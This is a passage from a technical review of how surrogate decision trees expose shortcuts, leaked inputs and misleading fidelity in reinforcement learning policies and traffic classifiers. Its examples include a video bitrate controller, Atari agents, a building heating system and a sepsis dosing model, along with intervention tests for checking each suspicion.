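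The surrogate was more useful for the repair. A reinforcement learning network has no labelled data set to rebalance, so engineers would usually change the reward and retrain for hours or days, with no guarantee of success. Metis's tree takes less than 40 seconds to fit, and it learns from a data set labelled with the network's own decisions. Meng and colleagues repeated the few examples of the neglected bitrates until each bitrate made up about 1% of the data, then fitted a new tree. The new tree scored about 1% higher than the network on average, and 4% higher at the 75th percentile on the mobile connections.

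This repaired the tree but left the network unchanged, so an operator who wants the benefit has to run the tree in the player. The new tree also describes the network less accurately because it no longer has the network's fault. The original tree is therefore the better one to read when looking for faulty inputs, and the improved tree is best treated as a separate policy.

### Connections unlike the training data

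Jacobs and colleagues inferred a different problem with Pensieve, "potential out-of-distribution samples," from Trustee's tree, which had a fidelity of 0.99. The data came from 3G connections recorded on commuter routes in Norway. The published paper gives this result in one row of a summary table, and the analysis is in a technical report. The paper calls this problem only "potential," whereas the team used altered or newly collected data to confirm the weaknesses of the classifiers it discusses at length, such as the one that missed all 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks.

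Independent evidence supports this concern. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared Pensieve with a simple hand-written rule based only on the buffer. Pensieve was clearly better when the training and test connections came from the same source, but typically worse, sometimes by a large margin, when they came from different sources. The comparison did not involve a surrogate, and the paper used the results to argue for monitoring the network's uncertainty while it runs.

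None of the connections that Dethise and colleagues describe averaged more than 4,550 kilobits per second, while a modern home connection may be ten or twenty times as fast. A tree fitted to the recorded connections has no thresholds at those higher speeds, so it sends all very fast connections to the same few leaves and will probably predict the top bitrate for them. The network's output, however, may keep changing as the data rate rises. A fidelity of 0.99 on Norwegian 3G connections therefore does not show that the tree matches the network on much faster ones. An engineer can spot this gap in Trustee's plots of input values, but only if they know what connections the player will be used on.

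### The Pong player that follows its opponent

The most convincing example of a spurious input comes from Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball so closely that its paddle's vertical position has a 99.9% correlation with the ball's. A network can therefore play well by moving its own paddle in line with the opponent's. The opponent's position is available whenever the network has to act, so it isn't leaked, but it is useful only against an opponent that follows the ball this closely.

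*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) studied the problem with a method called INTERPRETER. It uses CART to fit trees to a trained network over ten rounds of DAgger, adding 10,000 game steps in each round, and turns the best tree into a short Python program. The inputs are object positions, which another program reads from the game's memory. INTERPRETER also includes the difference between each pair of inputs, so a single split can test whether the ball is above the paddle.

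These differences supply the relative positions that Sieusahai and Guzdial suspected were missing from their Boxing trees. Programs that used them matched or beat the networks' scores in six of eight Atari games with 64 nodes, while even large trees without them did not come close. Including the differences makes the list of candidate splits much longer, and for some games the list exhausted the computer's memory. Kohler and colleagues shortened it by dropping inputs that never change, which cut the number of inputs for Seaquest from 172 to 54.

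When Kohler and colleagues tried VIPER's weighting in the original Atari version of Pong, it gave trees about the same score as plain DAgger gave trees of the same size. Bastani and colleagues had found a large advantage for the weighting in their own version of the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that their own use of differences, or their limit on the number of leaves, may explain the discrepancy. If so, an analyst can get a small tree without the weighting, which tends to hide inputs that rarely affect the reward.

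The Pong program contained six tests, one of which used the opponent's vertical position. Kohler and colleagues replaced that variable with the ball's position, without any retraining. The edited program played as well as before in the ordinary game. It also kept its performance in a modified game where the opponent stops moving after returning the ball, while the unedited program did worse.

The researchers already knew about the shortcut and credit its discovery to an earlier paper by Delfosse and others, which described games in terms of named objects and turned trained networks into sets of rules. That team had also devised the modified game, in which many policies failed, and had fixed the fault by retraining the network with the opponent hidden. INTERPRETER therefore shows that a short program can display a known shortcut and make it easy to remove, but it is weaker evidence that a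 reader would discover an unknown one.

The program is also uncertain evidence of what the network relies on. Because the positions of the ball and the opponent are so closely correlated, small random differences in the sample can decide which one CART uses. The network might rely on the opponent in every decision while the tree splits mostly on the ball, or the other way round. So the fact that one test in six uses the opponent's position does not mean that a sixth of the network's behaviour depends on it. Playing the modified game gives much stronger evidence, because the two positions are no longer closely correlated there.

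Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to compare Pong policies in four readable formats, including INTERPRETER's. The participants rated how well they could see which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether it chose the right action for the right reasons. INTERPRETER received the highest scores on all three. These ratings measure readability, so they don't show how many of the 19 would have objected to the opponent's position as an input without being prompted.

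In the same paper, Kohler and colleagues repaired a different kind of fault in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine. According to the manual, the goal is to rescue divers, but the game rewards the player for destroying enemies and not for picking up a diver, so the trained network neglected to bring divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the start of a 32-node program to make the submarine rise when a variable describing the first diver is above zero. The share of games in which the player saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

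The network used its inputs sensibly for the reward it received, so no input in the tree would look suspicious. A person had to compare the policy's behaviour with the manual to find the fault. As with the video player, the readable program was easy to repair, but the original network still had the fault.

### A perfect copy with extra inputs

Another of Kohler and colleagues' experiments helps check all these readings, because the rule behind the decisions is known. They ran an expert's rule for fertilising maize in a crop simulator, and INTERPRETER copied it the same way it copies a network, although the rule is not a reinforcement learning policy. As they describe it, the rule applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing.

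The resulting program reproduced the expert's decisions with 100% accuracy, but none of its tests uses the number of days alone. Each test subtracts another quantity, such as days since planting, grain weight or total plant mass, from a nitrogen value. A specialist from an international agricultural research organisation confirmed that the important inputs agreed with agronomic principles, since a crop's need for nitrogen changes as it grows.

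The expert's rule applies fertiliser on fixed days, so a farmer could follow it with a calendar. Two of the program's five tests combine the days since planting with the nitrogen value, and the other three depend on how far the plants have grown. The program could therefore go wrong in a year when drought slowed the plants' growth, while the expert's timing would stay the same.

The example shows that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and an expert's approval while using inputs the original policy ignores. The mistake is visible here because the original rule is written down. A neural network has no written rule to compare the tree with, so a plausible list of inputs needs to be tested on the network itself, even if a specialist has endorsed it.

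### Sensors in a heating system

The heating system is the closest of these cases to an ordinary industrial controller. *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Stieger, 2025) examined a network that controls the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of a simulated four-zone building. The network has 37 inputs, including temperatures, humidity, air flow, energy use and the time of day. Its outputs set the temperature and humidity for each zone and the share of fresh air, and choose one of several control strategies.

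Stieger had records of the network's operation but no access to the simulator, so could not use DAgger. Stieger used CART to fit two trees to two years of recorded decisions and held back a third year for testing. One tree predicts the settings and the other predicts the strategy. Both are six layers deep, a depth that gave close to the best results in cross-validation.

Both trees split first on the carbon dioxide level in the fourth zone, and further carbon dioxide readings appear just below. A separate method, which measures how strongly the network's output responds to each input, also ranked carbon dioxide first by a wide margin. According to Stieger, carbon dioxide matters to the heating controller because people breathe it out, so a high level means that a room is occupied and needs to be comfortable. Earlier research had used carbon dioxide to detect whether rooms were in use.

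That interpretation is reasonable, but Stieger presents it as an assumption. Even if it is correct, the input could mislead the controller in some situations. If somebody opens a window in a crowded room, the carbon dioxide level drops, and a controller that treats the gas as a sign of occupancy might stop heating the room while people are still in it. Whether this can happen depends on the building and on whether the simulator included open windows during training.

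In the tree for the settings, the second layer tests whether the outdoor carbon dioxide level is at most 561 parts per million. This split needs a different explanation, because the outdoor level does not depend on how many people are inside. It could matter for the share of fresh air, since outdoor air with more carbon dioxide is less effective at clearing a stuffy room. But outdoor air normally contains a little over 400 parts per million, so 561 is a strange threshold. A building engineer might ask where the outdoor sensor is, or how the simulator generates its values. The answer could reveal a fault in the data, though the split alone does not show that there is one.

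Stieger then tested how much the network needed its other inputs. Stieger kept the real values of the nine most important sensors and fixed each of the other 28 (76% of the total) at its long-term average. The table compares the network's original decisions in the final year with the trees' decisions and with the network's decisions when those 28 sensors were fixed.

| Compared with the original decisions | Trees with all inputs | Network with nine live sensors |
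|---|---|---|
| Same control strategy | 90% | 97% |
| Average difference in temperature setting | 0.78 °C | 0.75 °C |
| Average difference in humidity setting | 3.88 points | 3.43 points |
| Average difference in share of fresh air | 12 points | 4 points |

On average, the network with nine sensors was closer to the original than the tree was, but the tree was closer in six of the nine individual settings. The largest temperature difference with nine sensors was 1.23 °C, in the second zone, which people in the room might notice. All these figures come from recorded states, whereas in a real building a different setting changes the next temperature and humidity readings, and small differences could build up. Stieger's results show that the network makes similar decisions with far fewer sensors, but not that the building would be as comfortable or use as little energy.

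The shorter list makes it easier to look for faulty inputs, because tracing nine columns back to their sensors and checking when each value becomes available takes much less work than doing the same for 37. The risk is that a fixed input may matter only in rare conditions, such as a sensor that reacts to a fault in the boiler. Such an input could have almost no effect on an average over a whole year.

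Stieger compared two rankings of a network's inputs on small control problems, one from a surrogate tree and one based on the network's sensitivity. In one problem, balancing a pole on a cart, the inputs were the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. The tree ranked the cart's position last, while the sensitivity method ranked it first and the pole's angle last. Stieger then trained new networks without the input that each method ranked last. Networks without the position did slightly better than networks with all four inputs, though the difference was within the margin of error. Without the angle, one of the two training methods failed to learn the task.

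On a second problem, landing a spacecraft, the result was the opposite, and networks trained without the inputs that the tree ranked lowest usually did worse. Across both problems, networks solved the task 45.4% of the time when inputs were dropped based on the tree's ranking and 58.2% when they were dropped based on the sensitivity method's. Adding the two rankings together raised the success rate to 67.8%, which supports using a second method alongside a tree.

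These tests measure which inputs a new network needs to learn the task, not which inputs the original network uses. A network trained without the cart's position can balance the pole well, but the original may still have relied on the position because it was available. Stieger suggests that the original may have learned to keep the cart near the centre of the track. In that case, the sensitivity method described the network more accurately, even though it was a worse guide to which inputs to remove. To decide which method described the network better, someone would have to change only the cart's position in the original network's input and see whether the network pushes the cart in a different direction.

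## Testing whether the network really depends on the suspected feature

A suspicious split in a surrogate tree suggests that the network depends on the feature used in that split. An analyst can test this in three ways: alter the feature and rerun the network, remove the feature and train a new network, or collect data in which the feature no longer correlates with the right answer. Altering the feature tests the original network, whereas retraining produces a different one and so reveals more about the data. The best-documented tests were run on supervised classifiers of computer network traffic. Reinforcement learning policies need extra tests because their actions affect what they observe next.

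### Altering the input

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through an intermediate server. Jacobs and colleagues examined a published supervised neural network that distinguishes VPN traffic from ordinary traffic. It takes 784 bytes from each recorded session as input, and its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. The tree that Trustee extracted matched the network's output on every test case and had only three internal nodes, which tested bytes 49, 43 and 47.

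The researchers checked the raw recordings to find out what those byte positions held. All the ordinary sessions included an Ethernet header, which contains the hardware addresses of the two machines, but about 90% of the VPN sessions did not. From byte 40 onwards, the same position therefore held different information in the two classes. In most VPN sessions, byte 49 was a code for the transport protocol, either 6 or 17. In ordinary sessions, it was part of a hardware address and usually a higher number, so the tree's first test, whether byte 49 is at most 17, separated the classes almost perfectly. The exceptions included two machines whose addresses had a low number in that position. A classifier that works this way is detecting how the recordings were saved rather than characteristics of VPN traffic.

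If the network followed the same rule as the tree, it would misclassify every VPN session whose bytes 43, 47 and 49 looked like those of an ordinary session. Jacobs and colleagues made this change, then altered longer stretches of bytes:

| Bytes altered | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
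| 32 to 63 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

Altering the three bytes used by the tree made no difference. The tree had identified the kind of fault but not the exact inputs the network needed. A missing header shifts all the bytes after it, so many positions separate the classes about as well as byte 49 does. These positions nearly always agree in the original data, so a tree that uses three of them can perfectly match a network that uses many. An analyst who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the network did not have the fault. When several inputs share a cause, such as a missing header, the analyst has to alter them together.

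The last result, an average precision of 0.753 with a recall of 0.555, is closer to what happens when a network assigns nearly every session to the same class than to the coin flip Jacobs and colleagues compare it to. A coin flip would bring both precision and recall close to 0.5. Some of the drop in performance may also come from the random bytes, since no real session begins with 128 of them. Altering 128 bytes from a later part of each session would show how much.

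### Keeping the altered inputs realistic

Inputs often depend on one another, so changing only one can create an impossible state. Suppose the video player's last chunk was 7.4 megabits and took 3.7 seconds to download, at 2 megabits per second. If an analyst changes the data rate to 1 megabit per second and leaves the download time at 3.7 seconds, the two inputs contradict each other. The network's response may then be a poor guide to how it behaves in use.

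Editing the data behind the inputs and then recalculating them keeps the inputs consistent with one another. Jacobs and colleagues did this with Kitsune, a system that learns what normal network traffic looks like without labels and gives unusual traffic a high score. They tested its response to Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and other connected devices. The surrogate tree suggested that the score depended mainly on the number of packets in a given period. To check this, they spaced out the infected devices' requests in the original recording, keeping the packets in the same order, and had Kitsune recalculate its 115 inputs from the edited version. As the volume of traffic fell, the attack's scores dropped into the range of normal traffic.

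The edit also produced some unusually high scores for harmless traffic. Jacobs and colleagues think this happened because Kitsune's inputs are running statistics, so a change to the attack traffic can affect the values for the harmless traffic around it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call a change "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters other relevant parts of the system. For networks that play Atari games, they recommend changing the state of the game and letting the game draw the new picture, because editing pixels directly can produce pictures that the game would never show. They also examined 46 claims about reinforcement learning agents that rested on heat maps of important pixels, and found that only three had any further experimental support.

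Another way to keep altered inputs realistic is to build them from real data. Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021), in *Patch Shortcuts*, did this for a supervised network that detects cars in street scenes. Their readable model adds up evidence from small patches. They trained it on the same pictures and labels as the network, so it was not a surrogate, and they had to test any shortcut it revealed on the network itself. They selected patches without cars that the readable model treated as strong evidence of a car, such as trash cans and kerbs. They then copied each patch to every possible position in the picture it came from and counted how often the network wrongly changed its answer. The patches significantly affected the network.

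### Removing the input and retraining

Removing one suspicious input may not be enough. In the case of the nPrint traffic classifier, the surrogate tree split on the time-to-live counter. Jacobs and colleagues erased the bits of this counter and retrained the model, then did the same with other prominent inputs until only one field of TCP options remained. The model's F1 fell only from 0.999 with all 4,480 inputs to 0.990 with the options field alone.

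TCP options help two computers set up a connection and should not be enough to identify several kinds of attack. The result therefore suggests that the data was faulty because its attacks were so uniform that almost any part of a packet was enough to identify them. The original model also did badly on 12 hours of traffic from a university network, with an average F1 of 0.282. It recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts, in which an attacker tries to overwhelm a server.

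A large fall in performance after retraining would be harder to interpret. Removing blood pressure from a treatment policy's inputs would probably worsen its performance whether the readings were sound or leaked, because both kinds help to predict the outcome.

### Collecting data in which the link is broken

New data can expose a fault without the analyst having to guess which inputs to alter. The random forest's F1 fell from 1 to 0 on the 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks. Its earlier perfect score was based on only about three Heartbleed cases in the original test data.

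The new attacks also raise doubts about the surrogate tree, which identified Heartbleed by packet size. Jacobs and colleagues kept the packet sizes of the original attacks and mainly made the total time between the server's packets much shorter. If the new packets were still above the tree's threshold of about 12,000 bytes, the tree would have caught all 1,000 attacks, but the forest it was supposed to describe caught none. As in the VPN case, the tree led the researchers to a real fault but probably described the model's decisions inaccurately.

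*In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of test into a repeated procedure. The procedure is to train a model, read its surrogate tree, work out which part of the data collection caused any shortcut, collect new data and start again. The netUnicorn platform makes it easier to repeat the collection with a few changes. The researchers tried the procedure on four supervised models that detect attempts to guess a website's password. The training data came from a campus network and the test data from machines hosted by several cloud providers.

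| Round | Change in data collection | F1 on campus training data | F1 on cloud test data | First split in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 | Time-to-live counter |
| 1 | More varied machines | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 | Window size in the server's first packet |
| 2 | Separate connection for each guess, and more varied harmless traffic | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 | Average size of the data segments sent to the server |

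In the first data set, almost all the machines that produced harmless traffic had the same time-to-live value because the campus network had a simple layout. The models treated other values as signs of an attack, so most of their errors on the cloud data were false alarms. Using more varied machines removed this shortcut but barely improved the test scores of some models, because they had switched to another shortcut, the TCP window size. This value tells the other computer how much data the server is ready to receive. A busy server may reduce it, but Beltiukov and colleagues judged that it should be only weakly related to an attack. After the second change in data collection, they found no obvious shortcut in the trees.

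Deleting the suspicious inputs was less reliable. Without the time-to-live counter, models trained on the first data set scored between 0.55 and 0.87 on the cloud data. Without the window size, the two neural networks trained on the second data set scored 0.91 and 0.89, but the two models made of many decision trees scored only 0.58 and 0.63. Collecting twice as much data in the original way did not help, with scores of 0.51 to 0.57.

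The last round changed the attack, the amount of harmless traffic and its variety together, so it is unclear which change mattered most. The models also remained sensitive to details of the attack, even though the tree showed no obvious shortcut. When Beltiukov and colleagues switched to a different password-guessing program, the average F1 fell to about 0.85. Adding examples from that program to the training data brought it back above 0.9.

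In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of collecting new data is often to change the simulator and retrain. The CoinRun replication that spread the coins over more of each level did this in a single round, though the researchers already knew the shortcut.

### Single actions and whole episodes

An analyst needs to run two comparisons because a policy's action changes its next state, whereas a traffic classifier's output for one session does not affect the next session it receives. The single-action comparison gives the network the same state with and without the alteration and records whether it chooses a different action. The whole-episode comparison applies the alteration at every step and has the network continue from the states its actions lead to.

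The video player shows why both are necessary. Suppose the connection runs at a steady 2 megabits per second, the buffer holds ten seconds and the last chunk came at 1.85 megabits per second. If altering an input makes the network request 4.3 instead of 1.85, the chunk takes 8.6 seconds to arrive, which leaves 5.4 seconds in the buffer, and playback continues. The reward is 4.3 minus 2.45 for the jump in quality, or 1.85, the same as if the network had stayed at 1.85. If it requests 4.3 again, playback stalls for 3.2 seconds and the reward is −9.46. The single-action comparison would show that the network's choice had changed, but not how much reward the network would lose as a result.

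Conversely, an alteration may change many choices between neighbouring bitrates but hardly affect the total reward. Whole-episode comparisons also mix the direct effect of the altered input with the effect of the different states the network encounters after an action changes. Only the single-action comparison isolates the direct effect. For whole episodes, the analyst should run both versions on the same recorded connections and with the same random seeds, so that chance differences do not obscure the result.

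Neither comparison shows that an input is illegitimate. Altering the last data rate, for example, cannot distinguish a sound video player from one that treats that number as a forecast, because a sound player should respond to the change too. To test for the indexing error, the analyst should correct the index in the simulator and rerun the same network. If the network had relied on the leak, playback would stall, as in the tunnel example.

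A simulator also lets the analyst change how the world behaves. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games by overwriting values in the games' memory. One of the altered games is the version of Pong in which the opponent stops moving after returning the ball.

Blüml and colleagues argue that the altered game must be no harder than the original, because otherwise a lower score may reflect the added difficulty and not a shortcut. They checked this with more than 120 people, who each learned one of 15 games and then played both versions. People's scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in one and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the altered version had a new maze. Even the most robust of the standard deep reinforcement learning methods lost more than half its performance in ten of the 15 games.

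If a network fails at an easier version of a game, difficulty can't be the cause, but the test doesn't always identify which input is responsible. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road, and the altered version stops all the cars. A network that fails may have relied on the cars' movement, or it may respond erratically to a situation it has never seen. The Pong test is more specific because only the opponent changes. The program that Kohler and colleagues edited to follow the ball maintained its performance in the altered game, which suggests that the unusual situation alone was not the problem.

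### Policies trained on recorded decisions

With recorded data alone, an analyst can compare single actions but not whole episodes. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) compares single actions, without a surrogate, for two networks that recommend doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One network, MedDT, learns to imitate doctors' doses, and its inputs include past doses and a target for future reward. The other, HCT-RL, uses offline reinforcement learning with Q-values and does not receive past doses.

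Ren and Liao gave every patient the same value for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when the body's tissues are short of oxygen, throughout a 24-hour history. They raised this value in 15 steps and left all the other inputs unchanged. Treatment guidelines recommend more intensive treatment when lactate is high. As lactate increased, HCT-RL's average treatment, a combined measure of the two doses, rose by about 10%. MedDT's fell by about 15% and then partly recovered at the most extreme values. MedDT had done better on the standard scores, predicting doctors' doses more accurately and having a slightly higher estimated value under fitted Q-evaluation (65.29 against 63.43).

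Ren and Liao explain this result by saying that doctors often withdraw treatment from dying patients, who tend to have high lactate, and that MedDT learned to copy this. That is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because the records do not mark which patients had moved to comfort care. The altered histories are also unusual, since they combine very high lactate with other measurements from patients who may have been much less ill. Limiting the test to lactate values found in similar patients would make it more convincing. The two networks differ in several ways besides past doses, so measuring the effect of past doses would require a separate test that alters only them.

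Another of Ren and Liao's tests shows that an analyst still needs domain knowledge to interpret the result. When they added random noise to creatinine, a measure of kidney function, MedDT's doses changed 2.8 times as much as HCT-RL's. They count any response to creatinine as spurious, but a doctor might have good reason to give less fluid to a patient whose kidneys are failing, so some response may be correct.

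### When a lower score is the correct result

Removing a leak often lowers a policy's measured performance, because the leak had inflated the original score. Rhee tested for a similar effect in the stroke study, where the reward partly reflected how ill patients were before treatment. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information that excluded the treatment, then rewarded the policy for the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. With the same correction for early deterioration, the apparent gain over the doctors fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. For outcomes after one year, correcting the reward reduced the gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

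Such a correction may also remove some of the treatment's real effect. Rhee estimates this loss at about a quarter, but the initial gain fell by three quarters, so the loss cannot explain most of the fall. An analyst who saw only the lower score might have restored the old reward.

A fair test of a repaired policy compares it with the old one under the conditions both would face in use. For example, if the old treatment policy learned from blood pressures averaged over the wrong period, the comparison should give it the last readings available before each decision. The new policy may do better than the old one on these inputs even if it scores below the old policy's original, inflated score.

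With recorded data, this comparison still depends on off-policy evaluation. Frost and colleagues found fitted Q-evaluation reasonably accurate in their simulator when the data kept their original timing, which is one reason to repair the data before scoring either policy. Importance sampling may not work as an alternative. In Rhee's study, so few patients had received the treatments the new policy preferred that the effective sample size was 0.21% of the full sample.

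### An order of tests for recorded data

Suppose a surrogate tree for a treatment policy splits on blood pressure, and a reader suspects that the column includes readings from after the decision. The cheapest and most decisive checks should come first:

1. Trace the column through the code and compare it with the times in some raw records. If it includes later readings, it is leaked and has to be rebuilt, whatever the network does with it.
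2. In states that were not used for training, replace the suspect values with the last readings available before the decision, and count how often the network's action changes. For comparison, alter one input that should matter and one that shouldn't.
3. If the actions hardly change, alter all the columns that come from the same readings together, such as the average, the minimum and the latest change in blood pressure.
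4. Rebuild the data without the leak, train several new policies with different random seeds and fit a tree to each. Look for a second shortcut, as in the netUnicorn experiment. One new policy is not enough, because results can depend on the training set-up, as Sun and Tang found when they varied the length of the time bins.
5. Score the old and new policies on the rebuilt data, using only inputs that would have been available at the time.
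6. Test the new policy on data from a hospital that records blood pressure differently, or in a simulator if a realistic one exists. Before anyone acts on its recommendations, run it on live records and check that each input arrives in time.

If the first check confirms the leak, the second and third show whether earlier results depended on it. If neither changes the network's actions, those results may hold, but the column still needs repair because the next network trained on it could use the leak.

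## Where a surrogate misleads or misses the fault

Analysts often interpret a high-fidelity surrogate in place of the network, which *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) describes as an established strategy. This can go wrong even at 100% agreement, as it did with the maize program, which matched an expert's rule in every case while using other inputs.

### Inputs that stand in for one another

Suppose a treatment policy receives two yes-or-no inputs. One is a leaked entry recording whether the patient later went to intensive care. The other is legitimate and records whether a bedside alarm sounded before the decision. The two agree in 99% of cases. The network ignores the alarm and treats a patient exactly when the leaked entry is yes. A tree that splits only on the alarm matches the network in 99% of its decisions, and a doctor reviewing the tree would find nothing wrong. When the policy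 is deployed, the leaked entry is still blank at decision time, so the network never treats anyone.

With plenty of data, CART would choose the leaked entry, because it gives a perfect split. But many splits lie deep in a tree, where few cases remain. In a branch of 50 cases, the two inputs have a 61% chance (0.99^50) of agreeing in every case. Both splits are then equally good, and CART picks one arbitrarily.

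The cases where the inputs differ can show which input the policy uses. There are about 100 of these in 10,000 test cases, and the tree disagrees with the policy on all of them, so its fidelity is 99% overall but 0% on these cases.

The best real evidence comes from a power-grid controller. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a network to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated grid by moving equipment between busbars, the conductors that join lines inside a substation. They fitted a surrogate tree with 199 nodes, which agreed with the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. They compared the inputs each model relied on using permutation importance, which shuffles the values of one input and measures how much worse the model performs. The network relied mainly on how heavily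 the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar each piece of equipment was connected to. An engineer who read only the tree would think that the controller made little use of line loading.

Part of the difference may arise because the tree only loosely copies the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds also kept only states in which some line was above 85% of its limit, which left the tree less variation in loading to split on and may have added to the difference. The busbar positions reflect earlier switching, so the tree may partly be predicting the network's next action from its previous ones. Dmitruka and Freivalds acknowledge that permutation importance is unreliable when inputs are correlated.

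Other research has shown that surrogates with high fidelity can leave out the features that matter most to a model's decisions. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes work on "internal fidelity", which goes beyond comparing outputs and measures whether the surrogate and the model give similar weight to each input. A quicker check is to refit the tree without its most important input, leaving the network unchanged. If fidelity barely falls, the tree can use other inputs in its place, and the refitted tree shows which ones to suspect. An intervention test then has to alter the whole group, since the VPN classifier kept its score when researchers changed only the bytes in its tree.

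### High fidelity on familiar inputs

*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) points out that a large enough tree can match any model perfectly on any given data set. The tree can still disagree with the model elsewhere. Testing on held-out cases catches a tree that has merely memorised its examples, but it doesn't detect disagreements under conditions missing from both the training and held-out data.

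*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measured the effect on a supervised network that predicts house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to it. Within that range, the surrogate reproduced about 65% of the variation in the network's output. For the lowest incomes, this fell to 29%. For the highest incomes, it stayed at about 65% but the network's error rose by nearly 80%, so the surrogate's steady fidelity did not reveal that the network was predicting less accurately. The linear surrogate was a poor copy even within the training range, and a tree surrogate might degrade differently.

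A policy also meets new inputs because of its own actions. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, copied networks that play the battle game StarCraft II. They compared DAgger and VIPER with their own method, FIPE, which adds a penalty for differing from the network to the reward it tries to maximise. On a map with eight soldiers a side, the results were:

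| Surrogate | Agreement with the network | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, VIPER | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree, DAgger | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree, FIPE | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, FIPE | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine, FIPE | 76.9% | 78.8% |

Of the last two surrogates, which are not trees, one copies the network's action in the most similar recorded states and the other separates the actions with fitted boundaries. All five disagree with the network in a little under a quarter of decisions, yet one almost never wins and another wins most of its games. Liu and colleagues suggest that VIPER does badly here because its weighting discards too many examples of rare situations. Their penalty helped much more on a map with three soldiers a side, where their tree agreed with the network in 89.3% of decisions, compared with 66.0% for VIPER.

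More recent results show the same pattern. *ReShap* reports that, on a spacecraft-landing task, a tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return, while a logistic regression agreed in 73.0% and earned 198.4%. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports that, in the Atari game RoadRunner, a tree with only 54.7% fidelity outscored the network it copied.

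Measuring fidelity doesn't require correct answers, because the network supplies the labels. An engineer with a few thousand recorded states from fast home connections can check the video player's tree against the network without knowing the best bitrate for any state. A hospital can do the same with its own records before it knows how the patients fared. Counting the new states with values outside the range used to fit the tree also helps, because the tree has no thresholds there.

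### Rules lost in pruning

Jacobs and colleagues cut the tree for the attack classifier from 899 nodes to three branches. One of the three revealed the Heartbleed fault, but it survived pruning only because the researchers had first repeated the rare cases until the classes were balanced. The test portion of the original data held three Heartbleed cases and 680,000 cases of another attack. After balancing, the Heartbleed branch covered 7% of the samples. Top-$k$ pruning ranks branches by the number of cases they cover, so it would almost certainly have removed this branch from a tree fitted to the original proportions.

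An analyst can balance a policy's data by action in the same way. Balancing it by situation is harder, because the analyst would have to know in advance which rare situation contains the fault.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) tried removing the nodes that a decision-tree policy visits least and found that some of them are crucial to the reward. Their method therefore removes a batch of rarely visited nodes, runs the tree in the simulator and keeps the change only if the reward stays above a limit. Otherwise it halves the batch and tries again, until it has isolated the nodes that the reward depends on.

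Pruning by lost reward protects the tree's performance in the simulator, but it can remove evidence of a fault. In the video player with the indexing error, the method would keep the splits on the leaked data rate, because they earn reward there. It could discard a split that reflects a change in the network's action but has little effect on reward during training, even if the same choice would be harmful in use. An analyst can adapt the method by testing whether each cut reduces the tree's agreement with the network, instead of whether it reduces reward. Ringer and Tokic also keep a record of every accepted cut, and an analyst could search it for the last appearance of each input to see which inputs the finished tree no longer contains.

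The reported fidelity should be that of the tree people read. *ReShap* shows its trees three layers deep but reports the fidelity of the full trees. Jacobs and colleagues report fidelity both before and after pruning for the anomaly detector Kitsune, where pruning the tree to three branches lowered its fidelity from 0.99 to 0.94.

### A different tree after each fit

If two inputs are almost equally good choices for a tree's first split, a slightly different sample can change which one is chosen and alter the splits below it. Trustee therefore fits several trees and compares them.

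A user who finds ten branches too few can raise $k$ and run Trustee again, but Jacobs and colleagues warn that the new run will typically prune a different tree, so the extra branches may not belong with the first ten. The user can avoid this by saving the full tree and pruning the saved copy to several sizes.

Because the trees vary from sample to sample, fitting several can reveal a leaked input that a single tree misses. If a leaked input appears in 30% of the trees, a single tree misses it 70% of the time, but ten trees all miss it less than 3% of the time. The analyst should count how many trees each input appears in and also investigate those that appear in only a few. However, a high count shows only that the choice of input is stable. If the samples contain hardly any cases in which a leaked input and its stand-in differ, all ten trees may split on the stand-in.

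### Inputs without names

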